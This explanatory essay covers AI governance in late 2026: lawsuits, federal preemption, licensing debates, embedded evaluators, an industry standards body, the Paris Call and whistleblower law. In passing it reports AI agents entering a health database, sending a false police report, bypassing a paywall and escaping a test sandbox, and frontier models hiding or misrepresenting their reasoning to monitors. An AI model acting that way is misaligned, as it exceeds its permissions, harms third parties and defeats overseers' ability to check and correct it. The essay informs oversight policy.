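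On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to halt development of the most advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. The plaintiffs allege that companies' AI agents entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also helped write Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI.

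The groups must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, California has allowed private plaintiffs to use its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to deal with the practice, so the groups have a chance. They will find it harder to win the order they want, because a judge may be willing to forbid a particular kind of test but think that stopping a whole industry is a job for legislators.

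A third group of plaintiffs, by contrast, objects to efforts to slow AI development. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. Such an agreement would harm subscribers, who would get worse products or pay more for them.

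American competition law punishes agreements to limit competition, and several executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of one. Companies may also lobby the government together, which is largely what the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" did. A private agreement to pause would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society's members could not agree to suspend competition merely because they thought it unsafe.

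Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because companies can share research on securing tests without much legal danger, but a promise to delay products together is close to what the law forbids. Even if the suit fails, it may make company lawyers more nervous about a joint pause. Customers can sue developers for agreeing to be more careful, but the public has great difficulty suing developers that individually break their promises to be careful.

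### Washington's efforts to override the states

President Trump wants a single national standard for AI. His executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" one and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that aim, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The order can't repeal a state law by itself. The department has to persuade a judge, or Congress has to pass a statute. SB 53, by its own terms, gives way to federal law.

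In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little.

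Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would give developers a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft seems to have become law by early December.

Companies argue, fairly, that following fifty different sets of rules would waste effort better spent on safety. California and New York have partly addressed this concern by making their laws nearly identical. If Congress replaced SB 53 with the Senate's version, the public could be better protected, because no state official can now block a model under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The House version would give up much of the states' power in exchange for duties that large developers in California already have. Bonta's lawsuit might survive either version, depending on the final wording, because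 it rests on general laws that apply to any business.

### Should developers need permission?

The Senate draft raises the question of whether a developer should need a licence, or an official's approval, before it releases a powerful model. Drug companies and aircraft makers already need approval for their products. Supporters of licensing argue that SB 53 mostly punishes a company after it breaks a rule it wrote itself, which is no help if the first serious breach is a catastrophe. A developer that might lose its right to sell AI also risks far more than $1 million. Because the rule would bind every developer in the country, a careful one would lose less by delaying a release.

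Opponents reply that nobody can yet test a model well enough to justify an official stamp. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models, one of which is dangerous, and its tests catch a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time but also fail one safe model in ten. On average it would stop 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones. If releasing a dangerous model does damage H and blocking a safe one costs C, the reviews are worthwhile when

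0.8 × H > 1.9 × C

so H must be about 2.4 times C. A catastrophe would easily pass that test, which is why false alarms are not the best objection to licensing. A worse problem is that approval might make everyone less careful with the dangerous model the tests had missed.

Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they supervise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed. Licensing might also leave fewer companies in control of AI, because large developers could afford the cost of approval more easily than new rivals. A government that punished Anthropic for refusing its terms could use licensing to punish the next company that refused.

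That last danger already exists. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models under an arrangement the public can't examine. A licensing law could require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal to a court, which would make the power to block models harder to abuse than it is now.

Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. American laboratories that work with the most dangerous germs must register with the government and accept inspections before they begin, whether or not they ever sell anything. Lawmakers could require the same for tests in which a developer turns off the safeguards of a model that is good at hacking. An inspector would check that the sandbox is secure, that monitors are running and that someone on duty has the authority to stop the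 test. This would be a much smaller burden than licensing every model. An inspection before the July test might have prevented the attack, provided the inspector knew enough to find the flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

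## Outside evaluators and employees

Even a good inspector can check only what the company lets them see. Boards, regulators and the public get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to oversee, and they know least about internal deployment. Customers complain about a model the company sells and researchers probe it for faults, but outsiders can do neither with a model the company uses only internally.

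Outside evaluators can narrow this gap if the company gives them access. Employees already have access, and some know more than the board.

### Testing before release

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, these groups examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or hack.

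Governments do some of this testing. British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but it needs developers' permission to test unreleased models because no British law obliges companies to hand them over. AISI isn't a regulator and can't block a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also works through voluntary agreements with developers.

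CAISI's results may matter more because the White House has been willing to hold models back, based on what the advocacy group ARI (2026) called "unspecified criteria". A company therefore has good reason to cooperate with American testers.

In 2025 CAISI's tests found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That December, AISI reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also reported progress, a claim that is more credible from AISI than from the company selling the model. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

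But testers often have too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. Even a longer test just before release would come too late to prevent harm during development, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, and that such a test would reveal little about either.

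METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried to avoid these problems by assessing companies instead of single models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. METR still needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public facts.

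### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several developers promised to let outsiders, whom specialists call embedded evaluators, work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Embedded evaluators can read records of training runs, question engineers and follow up what they find, so they are much more likely to learn about a problem that nobody planned to show them.

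Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named two other evaluators: SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Mowshowitz, embedded evaluators are the only part of "pacing the frontier" that Anthropic's prospectus commits it to without waiting for its rivals.

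Altman had made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the pledge.

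| Group | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
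| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. According to Apollo, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from a report, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

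The rule about employees has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour. But it gives OpenAI the most control over evidence that is hardest to get from documents. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alert, and no written record of the alert survives. OpenAI could decline to confirm the story, and Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

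Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights such as the right to report a refusal "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. Apollo has already used them. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's warning that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm answer. Readers of the final reports will at least know that "no evidence" could mean Apollo couldn't look in the right place.

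Outside scrutiny has already led an AI developer to change its practices. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI widened the monitoring in response.

But although these groups can publish a warning or leave, none of them can stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the whole effort "may not amount to much" if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release but has little independent information. The evaluators and the committee would both be stronger if evaluators could take an urgent finding to the committee without going through OpenAI's managers.

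### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to check their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent actually did.

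The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

AI evaluators vary in how well they meet this standard. METR relies on donations and doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free access to models and computing credits. Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is harder to judge because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude with clients. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but it would be worse off if its own report frightened those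 clients away from Claude.

Goodfire has shown some independence. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to reporting that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks its role at OpenAI looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

The most important lesson from Gujarat is probably that the company being audited shouldn't choose the auditor. A developer that picks its own evaluators can replace a strict one with a more lenient one the next year, even if it pays neither of them. A central body could collect fees from every developer and assign evaluators itself.

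### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that might do part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the plan. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not seem to have opened by early December.

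The companies had first wanted the government involved. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, the heads of all three laboratories published plans that summer for outsiders to test models before release and for a single body to set standards and certify compliance. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

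Under the current plan, the authority would support testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. The founders have not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some of them think CAISI has too few resources for the job, but the two bodies might duplicate each other's work.

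The working group has discussed well-known people for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well, but Barnes would advise a body that certifies groups like her own, and Christiano already helps oversee one of the companies it would supervise. The Information's sources said the group had not yet approached some of the candidates.

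Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from the law. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join, and FINRA can fine or expel it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. The AI authority would have no such agency overseeing it, no law would require developers to join, and the companies have not said how it would enforce its standards.

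There is still a good argument for the authority. The companies understand the technology better than most officials, and they can agree on a technical standard in months, before Congress could pass a law. Shared testing rules would also ease the competitive pressure to cut corners. The authority's standards could later become law, as parts of the companies' safety frameworks did in California.

One objection to the authority is that it would bind the companies that already accept the need for it, while Meta and most developers of freely downloadable models are not expected to face assessment at first. Those outside it also worry that the three founders will write standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group with similar aims, said that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by setting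 up a new organisation. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

### What happened when chemical companies policed themselves

The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with local communities, but for many years no outsider had to certify that they did.

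Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger measured the results in two studies published in 2013, using data on thousands of plants from 1988 to 2001. They accounted for possible differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't.

| Outcome | Members' plants compared with similar plants outside the programme |
|---|---|
| Air pollution, weighted by how toxic it was | About 16% higher |
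| Likelihood of an accident | About 69% lower |

The programme apparently made pollution worse while greatly reducing accidents. The most likely reason is that an accident wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms people living nearby. Membership may also have reassured regulators and neighbours enough that they stopped pressing for cleaner air.

If AI developers behave the same way, their authority should be fairly good at preventing dangers that hurt the companies themselves, such as model theft. Developers would welcome good rules against theft because a thief could sell their most valuable product. The authority would be less reliable at preventing harm to outsiders, and least reliable where nobody could trace the harm to a particular company. The comparison isn't exact, because a large enough AI catastrophe would also hurt the company responsible.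 But pollution was a familiar problem that officials could measure, and self-regulation still failed to reduce it.

### The Paris Call

Governments joined a wider but looser agreement on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with the list still open to new signatures. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

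Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways to shut the models down, "including during training and internal use". This is the most useful part of the text because it covers the stage at which the July agents escaped. Signatories also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings, and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels to raise concerns about large-scale risks without fear of retaliation.

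The commitments are weaker than they appear. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration doesn't specify who decides that. They promise "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no general federal standard for frontier models. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties.

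*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the Paris Call also lacks shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, when the danger seemed more remote, so the Paris Call has fewer of the leading developers than the earlier agreement.

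### Agreements that kept former employees quiet

Employees can find out what a company is doing without its invitation, but the company can make it costly for them to talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

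Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained those terms and his signature. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

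Nobody can know what former employees would have said without these agreements, and some probably had nothing alarming to report. But for years, outsiders who took their silence as a sign that all was well did not know that it was partly required by contract.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticising the company over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

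The letter's main legal argument was that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, but much of what worried the signatories was legal. An engineer who thought a company was rushing out a dangerous model might have had no illegal act to report.

### What the law protects now

California's SB 53 partly closed that gap in January 2026 by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to directors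 at least every quarter.

Suppose one of the OpenAI staff who examined the alert of 27 June had wanted to warn the state. SB 53 would probably have covered the employee, because dealing with incidents was part of the job. But the employee would have needed good reason to believe that the agents posed a catastrophic risk, and an unexplained message board and a network scan might not have met that high threshold. The law also gives no protection to an employee who calls a journalist, or to a salesperson who happens to see something alarming.

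The European Union protects a wider group, including contractors and former employees. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But these protections do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco, and they apply only to reports of breaches of European law.

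Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would apply nationwide, cover contractors, and protect reports about serious dangers as well as crimes. An employee who was wrongly dismissed could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. The bill does not seem to have become law by early December 2026.

Even a good law mainly helps employees after their careers have been damaged. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent directors a memo warning that the company's security was too weak. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information, not for raising concerns. He said the company had told him the memo was a major reason. A court can settle such a dispute, but that may take years, and other employees will have decided long before then whether it is safe to raise concerns.

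### Staff who think the strongest models are unsafe

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

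Some sources think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer appreciated how serious the danger was.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that to improve security it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model. Both answers are relevant, but neither company disputed the central claim about control in its reported reply.

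More than two dozen anonymous sources is a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so we can't infer from the story what share of the staff agrees. The story is stronger evidence that some people with direct knowledge of the models are alarmed than that most of their colleagues are.

One idea under discussion is for AI companies to keep their most advanced models in-house and sell only what the models produce. That would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but no release would trigger an outside test, and a few executives would have the best models to themselves. If companies do this, embedded evaluators and employees will be almost the only people able to warn anyone else.

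### What holds employees back

Employees have power when they act together. Google's staff helped push the company out of a military contract in 2018, and OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision to fire the chief executive in 2023. The OpenAI case is less reassuring because the staff used their power to bring him back rather than restrain him.

Owning shares in the company is one reason employees may be cautious about speaking out. A safety researcher may own stock worth many years' salary and know that a public warning could reduce its value. At an unlisted company such as OpenAI, employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, which gives critics another reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's listing reduces this dependence, because staff who are free to sell their shares on the stock market can become financially independent of the company.

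Secrecy matters just as much. Suppose n people know about a hidden danger, and each has the same small chance, p, of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each employee who knows a secret independently has a 2 per cent chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent when five people know, 64 per cent when fifty know and 98 per cent when two hundred know. Real employees don't decide independently, since a single dismissal can frighten them all. But the calculation shows why a few executives may be able to keep a secret that a whole department would find hard to keep.

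Good security reduces the number of people who could notice a problem, because a company that fears spies will restrict what each employee can see. AI may reduce that number further. If agents do research that once needed a hundred engineers, a hundred fewer people could notice that something is wrong. A company could offset this by letting its safety staff see every major project and giving outside evaluators the same access.

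Many people joined these companies because they wanted AI to go well. That makes them more likely to object to recklessness, but it can also keep them quiet if they believe that their company is the most careful and that bad publicity would only help a worse rival. They can speak freely when their leaders agree with them. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei that made a similar case.

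Employees who lose faith in their company often resign. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo estimated that by August of that year, the number of people at OpenAI working on the dangers of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. A resignation can alert the public, especially if the person explains it. But the company then has one fewer employee who might object next time, and the person who left can no longer see what it is doing.
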